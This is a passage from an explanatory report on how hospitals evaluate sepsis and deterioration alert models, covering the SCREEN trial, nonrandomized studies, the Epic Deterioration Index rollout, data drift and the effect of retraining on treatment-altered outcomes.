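In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the alert, in a random order. This design suits a hospital that plans to launch an alert everywhere and may not want to leave half its wards without it. The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards*, used this design on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. At first, the software ran on all the wards without showing alerts. Every two months, five more wards began to receive alerts, until all 45 had them.

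SCREEN's alert used a simple rule, the quick SOFA score, rather than a trained model. The score gives a point each for breathing at least 22 times a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and confusion or drowsiness. Two points set off an alert to the nurse and the physician. The woman on the surgical ward in the earlier example would have scored one point, for her breathing, so she would not have set off an alert. Hospitals trained ward staff in advance, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that staff had to acknowledge each alert and document their response.

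The analysis of such a trial has to account for when patients were treated, because most patients without alerts come from early in the rollout and most patients with alerts come from late in it. Suppose mortality fell steadily from 4% to 3% over SCREEN's ten study periods for unrelated reasons, and the alert did nothing. In a simple comparison, mortality would be 3.7% without alerts and 3.3% with them, so the useless alert would appear to prevent 11% of deaths. Comparing wards with and without the alert within the same two-month period removes this error. The correction was important in SCREEN because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, during the first waves of COVID-19.

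Among the trial's roughly 60,000 patients, those on wards with alerts had a 15% lower risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days, after adjustment (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). When an alert went off, doctors who could see it were 1.3 times as likely to order a lactate test within 12 hours and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. On wards with alerts, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, but more started dialysis, and there were more emergency calls for cardiac arrest and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often follows antibiotic treatment.

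The changes in treatment make it more plausible that the alert caused the fall in deaths. The result also shows that an alert can be useful without a sophisticated model. The benefit may not carry over to hospitals that already catch most sepsis early. The Saudi study compared a new alert, with training and an expected response, against no electronic screening, whereas a hospital that uses NEWS already screens patients for deterioration.

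### Pooling the randomized trials

Taken together, the trials are much less conclusive than SCREEN or CONCERN alone. Yin and colleagues found 28 randomized trials of ward monitoring and alerts, but only six met their criteria for a main analysis of deaths. For predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31), so the data are compatible with anything from a 39% reduction in the odds of death to more than a doubling. For rule-based alerts, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30).

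These figures exclude the two largest positive trials. Yin and colleagues left out CONCERN because it included both wards and intensive care units and reported hazard ratios, and they left SCREEN out of the main analysis because it followed patients for 90 days instead of 30. With SCREEN included, the odds ratio for rule-based alerts was 0.86 and the interval narrowed to 0.53–1.41. The estimate for predictive models comes from only two trials, the St. Louis trial in which the rapid response team was paged and the one in which clinicians moved patients between beds.

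The pooled result is better read as a lack of evidence than as evidence that alerts fail. The average also has limited meaning because the interventions differ so much. The same score could trigger an email to a nurse manager in one hospital and an alert with training and a documented response in another. A hospital would learn more from the one or two trials that most resemble its own plan.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports another trial, of a related technology, in which a model checked the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients for signs of a high risk of death. Doctors received warnings about high-risk patients in the alert group, and fewer patients in that group died. Taj and colleagues note that the effect was concentrated among high-risk patients. An effective alert should produce this pattern, because it can't help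 patients who never trigger it. If low-risk patients had improved just as much, something other than the alert would be the likelier cause.

### Comparisons without random assignment

Most reports of saved lives come from nonrandomized studies. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of live AI systems. Four found lower mortality, and three of those four were not randomized. The three nonrandomized studies, which tested COMPOSER, Kaiser Permanente's alert program and TREWS, have different weaknesses.

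#### Before and after

The University of California San Diego launched the COMPOSER sepsis model in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina and colleagues (2024) used data from before the launch to predict what sepsis mortality would have been over the next five months without the model. They predicted 11.4%, and the actual figure was 9.5%. Staff also completed the recommended package of sepsis care 5 percentage points more often.

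The prediction can account for trends and seasons visible in the earlier data, but not for other changes that coincide with the model's introduction, such as a new doctor, a milder winter virus or a training campaign. Alerts can also change which patients are counted as having sepsis. If they lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, some patients with mild infections will meet the definition who wouldn't have before. These patients rarely die, so sepsis mortality falls even if every patient has the same outcome as before. A hospital can check for this by counting deaths among all emergency admissions, whatever their diagnosis.

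#### Adding hospitals or wards without the alert

A before-and-after study is more convincing if it also follows similar wards that never get the alert. Verma and colleagues (2024) did this for CHARTwatch, a model that predicts patient deterioration, at a hospital in Toronto. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes how they compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to specialty units that had no alerts. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% in general medicine and from 2.1% to 1.9% in the specialty units. Two-fifths of the improvement in general medicine might therefore have happened without the model. The remaining difference of 0.3 percentage points was too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

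Kaiser Permanente introduced its deterioration program, in which remote nurses screen the alerts, at 19 hospitals one after another. According to Taj and colleagues, the 2020 evaluation covered 43,949 hospitalizations in which the deterioration score passed the threshold. It compared patients at hospitals that had started the program with patients at hospitals that had not yet started it. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

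Because hospitals with and without the program operated at the same time, a general improvement in care can't easily explain the result. But Kaiser did not randomize the order in which hospitals started, so the first ones may have been better organized. The result also reflects the whole program, including the nurses, rather than the model alone.

#### Prompt against late responders

The best-known result for TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, comes from Adams and colleagues (2022), who studied 6,877 patients with sepsis, all flagged by the system before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

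Every hospital in the study used TREWS, so the comparison measures the benefit of answering an alert promptly, not of having the alert. Even that benefit is uncertain. A provider who answers late may be dealing with other emergencies, which would also delay the patient's tests, fluids and nursing checks. A patient with unusual symptoms may get a slow response and also be less likely to survive. Adams and colleagues could adjust for what was in the record, such as age and laboratory results, but not for how busy the ward was.

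*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a trial of a cardiac arrest model, has the same weakness in a more severe form. In the trial, 2,906 ward patients triggered an alert. The researchers split them into those whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours (1,409 patients) and everyone else. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second.

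A patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone came to reassess her, would fall into the second group. The first group includes only patients who had no arrest before staff responded. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in the first group and 31 in the second. If about eight of the 31 happened before staff had a fair chance to respond, the difference disappears. Researchers can avoid the problem by starting follow-up at the same point for every patient, for instance by following only those who had no arrest in the first 24 hours. Random assignment solves it more completely. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of such a system at several hospitals.

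#### Just above and just below the threshold

An alert threshold creates something close to an experiment. A patient whose Deterioration Index peaks just above the threshold is hardly sicker than one whose score peaks just below it, but staff get an alert about only one of them. If outcomes improve abruptly at the threshold, the alert is the likely reason. The estimate is

(average outcome as the score approaches the threshold from above) − (average outcome as it approaches from below).

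*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method at Stanford, where an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to discuss the patient's condition. The Hospitalist reports that the study included 9,938 patients between January 2021 and November 2022. The main analysis used the 963 patients with scores close to the threshold. Among them, the alert lowered the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

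Patients on both sides of the threshold were in the hospital in the same months and under the same staff, so neither a trend nor a training program can explain the difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be very small. The outcome is also ambiguous, because two clinicians already discussing a patient at the bedside may not need to call the rapid response team, and calls could fall without the patient being any healthier. The study did not establish an effect on deaths.

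An Epic spokesperson cited this study in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* as showing a 10% reduction in escalations for hospitalized patients. The figure is in percentage points and applies to patients near the threshold, who made up about a tenth of the study's patients. Patients with much higher scores may gain less from an alert because their nurses already know they are deteriorating.

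### A low-ranked score and fewer deaths

The Epic Deterioration Index has had some of the best results after launch of any widely used score, although its accuracy figures are among the lowest. It ranked fifth of six scores in a comparison by Edelson and colleagues at Yale New Haven.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 |
| NEWS | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 |
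| Modified Early Warning Score | 0.757 |

Epic's spokesperson replied that a study at Vanderbilt had found that the index predicted deterioration three and six hours ahead better than NEWS and the Modified Early Warning Score did. The ranking may therefore vary between hospitals.

In July 2026, Nahass and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* on the index's rollout at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals, where a high score triggers a page to the rapid response team. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients (those with scores above 60, according to Pennic). Their in-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% afterward (adjusted odds ratio 0.82).

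These findings are compatible, because AUROC also reflects how well a score ranks patients whom the team would never visit. Before the rollout, almost one in four patients with a score above 60 died in the hospital. An index that identifies a group this sick can usefully direct a team, even if another score would have identified a somewhat better group. It remains uncertain how much of the fall in deaths came from the pages.

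Measured differences between the earlier and later patients explain about a quarter of the improvement. The odds of death fell from 0.300 to 0.229, a ratio of 0.76, but the ratio adjusted for those differences is 0.82. If the adjusted ratio is right, the program lowered mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, which is 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients instead of the unadjusted 4.5.

#### The response team

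The most direct explanation for the fall in deaths is that the rapid response team saw more patients. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response activation rose by 12.2 percentage points. If these extra patients had the average 23.1% risk of dying and the team saved everyone who would have died, there would be 2.8 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients (12.2 × 0.231), which is less than the effect of 3.3. Since a real team would not save everyone, the extra visits can account for the whole effect only if they went to patients much sicker than average.

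The pages could also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have visited anyway. The activation rate doesn't measure this, but the time from a score above 60 to the team's arrival would. Evidence from elsewhere does not suggest that response teams save lives on this scale. In three randomized trials of programs that combined simple warning rules with a response service, Yin and colleagues found no clear reduction in cardiac arrests (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14). RWJBarnabas Health reports that transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly, so any benefit must have come mostly from better care on the ward.

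#### Training and awareness

The hospitals trained their clinicians and displayed the index in the patient record in the same rollout. A nurse who has just completed a course on deterioration may call for help earlier whatever the patient's score. The researchers credit the combination of education, awareness, alerts and pages, and the effect of each can't be determined from the study.

RWJBarnabas could use Stanford's method to isolate the effect of the pages. Patients with a peak score of 58 and patients with a peak score of 62 had equally well-trained nurses, but only the second group triggered a page. If mortality after the rollout drops just above a score of 60, the pages are helping. If it rises smoothly with the score, training or some other change better explains any improvement.

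#### Trends in hospital care

Mortality may have been falling at these hospitals before the rollout, or at hospitals that never used the index. In Toronto, the units without CHARTwatch also improved. Kaiser's evaluation used hospitals that had not yet started its program as the comparison, and the same design would be ideal for RWJBarnabas. But after the pilot at its main hospital, RWJBarnabas added the other ten quickly, so there was little time when only some hospitals had the program. A slower launch in random order would have taken a few more months and produced much stronger evidence.

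Mortality among patients with low scores provides a rough check on whether the pages reduced deaths. The team received no pages about these patients, so if their mortality fell by the same proportion as that of patients with high scores, something other than the pages probably caused the decline.

#### Who crossed the threshold

The mix of patients classed as high-risk may have changed. The index depends on what staff record, and nurses who know a score is on display may take vital signs more often. More readings give each patient more chances to score above 60 briefly, and patients who pass the threshold this way are less sick than the rest.

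Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 patients crossed 60 before the rollout and 231 of them died. After the rollout, the same 1,000 cross and the same 231 die, but another 331 patients with a 5% risk of death also cross. Mortality in the high-risk group would fall from 23.1% to 18.6%, the figure that RWJBarnabas reported, even though no lives were saved. Adjusting for age and illness would correct some of this error but probably not all of it.

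Successful treatment could push the figure the other way. If the index prompted a nurse to act when a patient's score was 50, that patient might never reach 60, and the high-risk group would be left with the patients who were hardest to help. The hospitals can avoid this problem by reporting deaths per 1,000 ward admissions, since the index doesn't affect who is admitted. They should also count deaths within 30 days of admission. If a rapid response visit leads to a discussion of goals of care and the patient goes home with hospice, in-hospital mortality falls even though the patient still dies.

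Epic's summary of the program is harder to interpret than the study. A company spokesperson said the index had saved an estimated 100 lives at RWJBarnabas and lowered mortality among patients transferred to intensive care by nearly 30% within six months. But alerts can change which patients go to intensive care, and if clinicians transfer patients earlier, when they are less sick, mortality among transferred patients will fall whether or not the transfers helped.

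The RWJBarnabas result makes it likely that a program built around the index can help very sick patients, especially alongside Stanford's finding, which doesn't have the same weaknesses. Neither study shows that the hospitals needed this particular index. Paging the same teams based on a NEWS2 score might have worked just as well, and eCART might have worked better. Yin and colleagues found no randomized trial that compared a predictive model directly with a rule-based score. RWJBarnabas is now evaluating alerts for patients whose scores are rising quickly, and it could introduce these in stages, with the order of hospitals chosen at random.

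## Failures caused by changes in data, patients and practice

A program that helped patients in a trial will keep helping patients only if its model works as well as it did then. The model can become less accurate when a laboratory renames a test, an upgrade moves a field in the record, or doctors start treating an illness earlier. It usually still produces scores that look normal, so staff may not notice the problem.

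*Drift* is a change over time in a model's inputs, its patients, or the relation between inputs and outcome. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts the causes of drift into changes in technology, patients and behavior. The table also includes faults present from the first day, which occur because the live data differ from the data used in development.

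| Cause | What happens | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data differ from the research copy | Values arrive late, staff correct them afterward, or two databases code them differently | Live scores differ from scores recalculated later for the same patients | Compare the two versions input by input |
| Renamed test or drug code | The software can't find the value and fills in a default | Missing values jump overnight | Count missing values for each input every day |
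| Software upgrade | Fields move, or rules switch off | Alerts stop or multiply on the day of the upgrade | Run made-up test patients through the system before and after |
| New device, test method or charting template | Similar patients get different readings, or more of them | One input changes on one ward or at one site | Compare that input before and after, by site |
| Different patients | More or fewer patients resemble those the model scores highly | The share of patients flagged changes | Compare the patient mix and review a sample of flagged charts |
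| New treatment or guideline | The same readings lead to different outcomes | Predicted risks and event rates move apart | Compare them within bands of the score |

### Faults present at launch

When Stanford's blood test models lost accuracy in their silent run, Corbin and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the loss came from the live data and how much from the passage of time. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, separated the two effects for a University of Michigan model that estimates each inpatient's daily risk of a *C. difficile* infection. They ran the model silently on live data from July 2020 to June 2021, then scored the same patients again using data from the research warehouse.

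| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Research copy, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research copy, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live data, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 between the original test and live use. This splits into a change over time and a change of data source:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016.

The model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, but the loss from using live data was larger than this gain. Only 188 patients had the infection that year, and the loss was not statistically significant. Other hospitals may not see the same loss, but the method is worth copying.

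The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. It got worse mainly with time. Only 0.7% of patients were infected, so giving everyone a risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's scores were therefore much too high as probabilities in both years, and they rose further in the second, so Ötles and colleagues' description of the calibration as fair seems generous. At a fixed threshold, the PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

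The researchers also compared the model's 8,070 inputs in the live data and the research copy. They found that 77% differed at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Most of these differences hardly mattered. To find those that did, they took the first half-year of live data and replaced one group of inputs at a time with the research version. Replacing past medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing current medications raised it by 0.005 and replacing patients' locations by 0.003, while replacing vital signs made the model slightly worse.

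Some of these faults were easy to fix. For example, the two sets of software processed location codes differently, but could share one program for that step. Others came from the way hospitals keep records. The start and end dates of a drug change as doctors revise the treatment, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. Ötles and colleagues replaced drug orders, which doctors often cancel, with records of the drugs patients had received, which appear later but change less.

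Problems with the feed of admissions data caused the largest errors by stopping the live model on 10 of 356 days. Of the 46 patients whose live and recalculated scores differed by more than 0.5, 41 had been in the hospital during many of the days when the model did not run.

At Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, the loss was far greater. Beus, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Degradation between Development and Deployment of a Predictive Model*, tried to deploy a model that predicts bloodstream infections in children with a central line, a catheter in a large vein. The AUROC was 0.97 on past records and below 0.60 on live data, despite repeated attempts to fix it. They identified three main causes:

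- *Train/serve skew*: the live software calculated inputs differently from the software used in training.
- *Leakage*: some inputs contained later information, as billing codes did in the models that Ramadan and colleagues reviewed.
- *Overfitting*: the model had learned peculiarities of its training patients that did not apply to others.

Leakage and overfitting would have inflated the 0.97, so accuracy fell by less than it appeared to. Beus and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributed. They also suspect that the model was too complex, that testing and logging were inadequate, and that the developers handed the model over poorly to the deployment team.

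The model's complexity made differences between training and live use more likely. It needed many inputs summarized in eight-hour windows, going back as far as 56 days, so the live system had to join the current day's data to a separate store of older data. The simpler Michigan model sorted each measurement into one of five ranges, so a slightly different value often made no difference. A hospital can find differences between training and live inputs before anyone looks at an AUROC by preparing the same patient's inputs with both sets of software and comparing them one by one.

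### Renamed codes and software upgrades

A model that works at launch can fail later because of a change in another system. The best-documented cases involve simple alerts. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. Someone changed the drug's internal identification number in another system, but the alert's rule still used the old number, so the alert did not appear for patients who started the drug after the change.

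This fault would have been hard to notice. The alert applied only to patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year, so the first missed reminder would have come about a year after the change. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study, nearly all health systems surveyed had experienced malfunctions of this kind, and most had experienced at least one in the previous 12 months.

The same error in a risk model may be even harder to notice, because the other inputs still produce a plausible score. Suppose a logistic regression model gives lactate a weight of 0.4, as in the earlier example, and the laboratory renames the test. The software finds no result for a patient whose lactate is 5 and fills in a typical value of 1.5. This multiplies her predicted odds of sepsis by e^(−0.4 × 3.5), or about 0.25, so a predicted risk of 30% falls to about 10%. The software shows no error message,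 and most other patients' scores hardly change. Anyone counting the patients with no lactate result would notice the fault on the first day.

A code can also cover more drugs than it should. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which alerts failed because of how the record represented the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included drugs that don't enter the bloodstream in meaningful amounts. Some faults produced false alerts and others suppressed correct ones. A sepsis model that takes antibiotics as an input could wrongly count antibiotic eye drops in the same way.

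*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organizations and record systems. Updated code sets, software upgrades and moves between computing environments all caused malfunctions. Finlayson and colleagues describe a subtler case in their supplement. A model that predicted death in intensive care suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital changed its data management software, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. After researchers changed how they prepared the inputs, the model worked with data from both programs.

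Staff notice sooner when a system sends too many alerts than when it sends too few. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that missing alerts can go undetected for long periods. To catch them, a hospital can keep a set of made-up patients with known correct scores and run them through the system after every upgrade. If a test patient with a lactate of 5 no longer triggers an alert, the team can look for the cause before the change affects real patients.

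Even when staff report a fault, they may need numbers to persuade others. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes infusion pumps that stopped receiving the drug rate from the patient record. Staff noticed, but early questions about whether recent upgrades were to blame produced no results. The pump data then showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 over the previous two months. The upgrades were the cause, and the hospital quickly designed a fix.

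### New devices, tests and charting habits

New equipment can change a model's inputs without any software fault. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients with similar characteristics, such as age and pain, whose X-rays were also similar in scanner type and urgency, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned which scanners and requests were associated with fractures, so replacing a scanner could make it fail. The paper also points out that more careful measurements can make a model less accurate if it learned from rougher ones.

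Changes in how often staff measure something can affect a model's scores as much as changes in the readings. If a new charting template required twice as many routine vital sign checks, for example, CONCERN could show more yellow and red icons even if patients were no sicker. A model may also give higher scores to patients with a lactate order because clinicians tend to order the test when they are worried. If the hospital then adds lactate to its standard admission orders, everyone's score may rise.

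In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated deploying a model that predicts death in the hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 general medicine patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. To detect data shifts, they compared the distribution of the model's outputs between two groups of patients. This method did not require data on who had died, so it could be used before the outcomes were available.

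In 2015, two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage), but the detector found no shift. At another hospital, it found shifts when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases after these shifts, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change.

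The new troponin test could have changed many readings without changing the scores much, and the detector responds only to the scores. This is useful if the aim is to find changes that affect care. But the detector could miss a change that makes the scores inaccurate without altering them, such as a new treatment that lowers everyone's risk.

The losses in particular diseases are less certain than they look. Some of the disease groups were probably small, and the margins of error that Subasri and colleagues report come from training the model five times, not from the number of patients.

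### Different patients

In spring 2020, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model began sending many more alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted patients at hospitals in four health systems who had a score of 6 or more, allowing each patient one alert a day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
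| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported that there were too many.

Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if the wards had lost only patients without alerts, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase, to 21%, came from 410 more alerts a day.

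It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues, whose letter has a Michigan co-author, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is plausible, because a patient with COVID-19 can have a fever, fast breathing and low oxygen without a bacterial infection. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have correctly identified patients who were becoming critically ill. Reviewing the charts of a random sample of flagged patients would have helped settle the question.

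Pausing the alerts may have been sensible either way. Many hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, told the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

The mix of patients can also change when a health system buys another hospital or extends a model to a new site. In Toronto, a model trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals without a detectable shift. But a model trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic hospitals, where its AUROC for patients aged 65 or older fell by 0.05. Subasri and colleagues suspect that the larger share of nursing home residents at community hospitals contributed to this.

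The detector found no shift over the whole pandemic period, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. They report that retraining the model after each detected shift gave an AUROC 0.44 higher than leaving it unchanged. This is hard to believe, because even if the retrained model had been perfect, the original would have had an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing.

### New treatments and the loss of calibration

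Changes in treatment often worsen a model's calibration without lowering its AUROC. Suppose the example hospital has a well-calibrated model that sorts its 10,000 admissions into three risk bands. New hygiene rules then halve the rate of sepsis in every band, but the model's predictions stay the same.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Sepsis cases before | Sepsis cases after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 40 |
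| 6% | 1,500 | 90 | 45 |
| 26% | 500 | 130 | 65 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 150 |

The AUROC is 0.80 before and after the change because the bands keep their order, but the model now predicts twice as many cases as occur. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 5%, the PPV falls from 11% to 5.5%. Of its 2,000 flags, 1,500 are for patients in the middle band, whose true risk is now 3%, below the hospital's own threshold.

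EuroSCORE, which predicts death in the hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk between 2001 and 2011. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% did. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Patients had become older and sicker by the model's measures, which raised the predictions, while better surgery and anesthesia lowered the death rate.

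Researchers trained models to predict kidney injury on patients at American veterans' hospitals from 2003 and tested them on patients up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. An event rate can also fall because staff act on the score and prevent events, in which case the model may not be at fault.

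A hospital should also check whether the event itself has changed or only the way staff record it. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of new American billing codes and payment rules for sepsis, after which hospitals almost immediately recorded severe sepsis 2.8 times as often. Reported mortality among these patients fell, probably because hospitals were counting milder cases. A model tested against billing codes would have seemed to underestimate the risk of sepsis, even if the number of patients with sepsis had not changed. Comparing the codes with laboratory results and deaths would help to show whether the disease or the recording had changed.

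#### Changes that do no harm

The three bands also show why a large change in inputs does not always make a model less accurate. Suppose the hospital keeps the same hygiene rules but cancels planned operations, which removes half of the patients in the lowest band. The average patient is now much sicker, and the share of patients flagged rises from 20% to 33%, although the hospital has the same 2,000 flags to deal with. But the predictions are still correct in every band, the PPV is still 11%, and the AUROC is 0.82. An alarm based on the inputs or on the share of patients flagged would go off even though the model was still working as well as before.

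### Models that stayed accurate

Some models maintain their discrimination for years. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on patients from later years, up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly for any of the models, and neither hospital had a surge in alerts during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, possibly because the labels for sepsis and delirium came from billing codes and those for kidney injury from standard clinical criteria.

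This is encouraging, but the test was easier than live use. The study tested each model on past records at the end of the stay, when all the data were available. Billing codes don't show when sepsis began, so a score that rose only after the diagnosis could count as correct. The study's affiliations also include Dedalus HealthCare, which develops such models.

Even a long gap between training and use may worsen a model's performance only moderately. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

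The German results also show that a model's AUROC can stay stable while the workload from its alerts grows. At one hospital, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021, and the share of patients with sepsis was the same in both years, but the share of patients with an alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think this was probably because staff were recording more observations for each patient. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic and did not occur at the other hospital.

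They found no significant change in net benefit, even though alerts increased by 45%. This is because the threshold was low, at a predicted risk of 2.67%, where each false flag offsets only about 1/36 of a correct one. Five more false flags per 100 patients therefore reduce net benefit by only as much as losing 0.14 correct flags, but nurses still have to assess five more patients.

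## When acting on predictions changes the outcomes being measured

A model's measured accuracy can also fall because staff use it well. Suppose a deterioration model scores 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them. If nobody acted, 300 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others would have an emergency. A response team visits the flagged patients and prevents 100 of their 300 emergencies.

| | If nobody acts on the flags | If the team acts on them |
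|---|---|---|
| Emergencies among 1,000 flagged patients | 300 | 200 |
| Emergencies among 9,000 other patients | 100 | 100 |
| PPV | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 67% |
| AUROC, using only flagged or not flagged | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The model made the same predictions in both columns. The 100 patients whom the team saved count as false alarms because their records show a flag but no emergency. Their outcomes are *treatment-altered*, meaning they differ from what the model predicted because clinicians acted on the prediction.

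Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better a model and the response to it are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). In one simulation, first published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, they gave extra treatment to some of the patients flagged by a published model and removed some of those patients' adverse outcomes. The AUROC dropped significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model had not changed. In another simulation, a rise of 16 percentage points in the chance of treatment made the observed sensitivity wrong by about 40% and the PPV by about 65%. Both results depend on how effective the simulated treatment was.

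Poor accuracy is not usually a sign of success, though. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this effect could help explain results like the low accuracy of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan. That explanation is unlikely there because the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, and alerts can't have changed the outcomes of patients who never triggered one. For the model's true sensitivity to be 60% instead of the measured 33%, it would have had to flag about 2,560 patients heading for sepsis, and staff would have had to prevent two-thirds of those cases. No trial of a sepsis alert has shown an effect close to that.

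Acting on a score can also make it look better than it is. Many deterioration models count a transfer to intensive care as an event. If the response team in the example prevented 100 emergencies but also transferred 100 flagged patients as a precaution, the PPV would stay at 30%. A hospital therefore has to know which outcomes its own response can prevent or cause.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

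A hospital that sees the PPV fall from 30% to 20% may refit the model to recent data. The new model estimates these patients' risk at 20%, which is correct for patients who get a visit. But if the alert threshold is 25%, the new model no longer flags them. The team stops visiting, and the 100 emergencies that the visits had been preventing occur again. At the next refit, the estimated risk returns to 30%, the model flags these patients again, and the cycle repeats.

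Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out when this happens. Let h(s) be the event rate among similar patients when the model gives them a score of s and staff respond to it. Each refit replaces the score with the rate that followed the last one:

new score = h(old score).

A higher score leads to more treatment and therefore fewer events, so h slopes downward. Refitting leaves only one score, s*, unchanged. If the slope of h at s* is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at exactly s*. If h slopes gently enough, they converge on s*.

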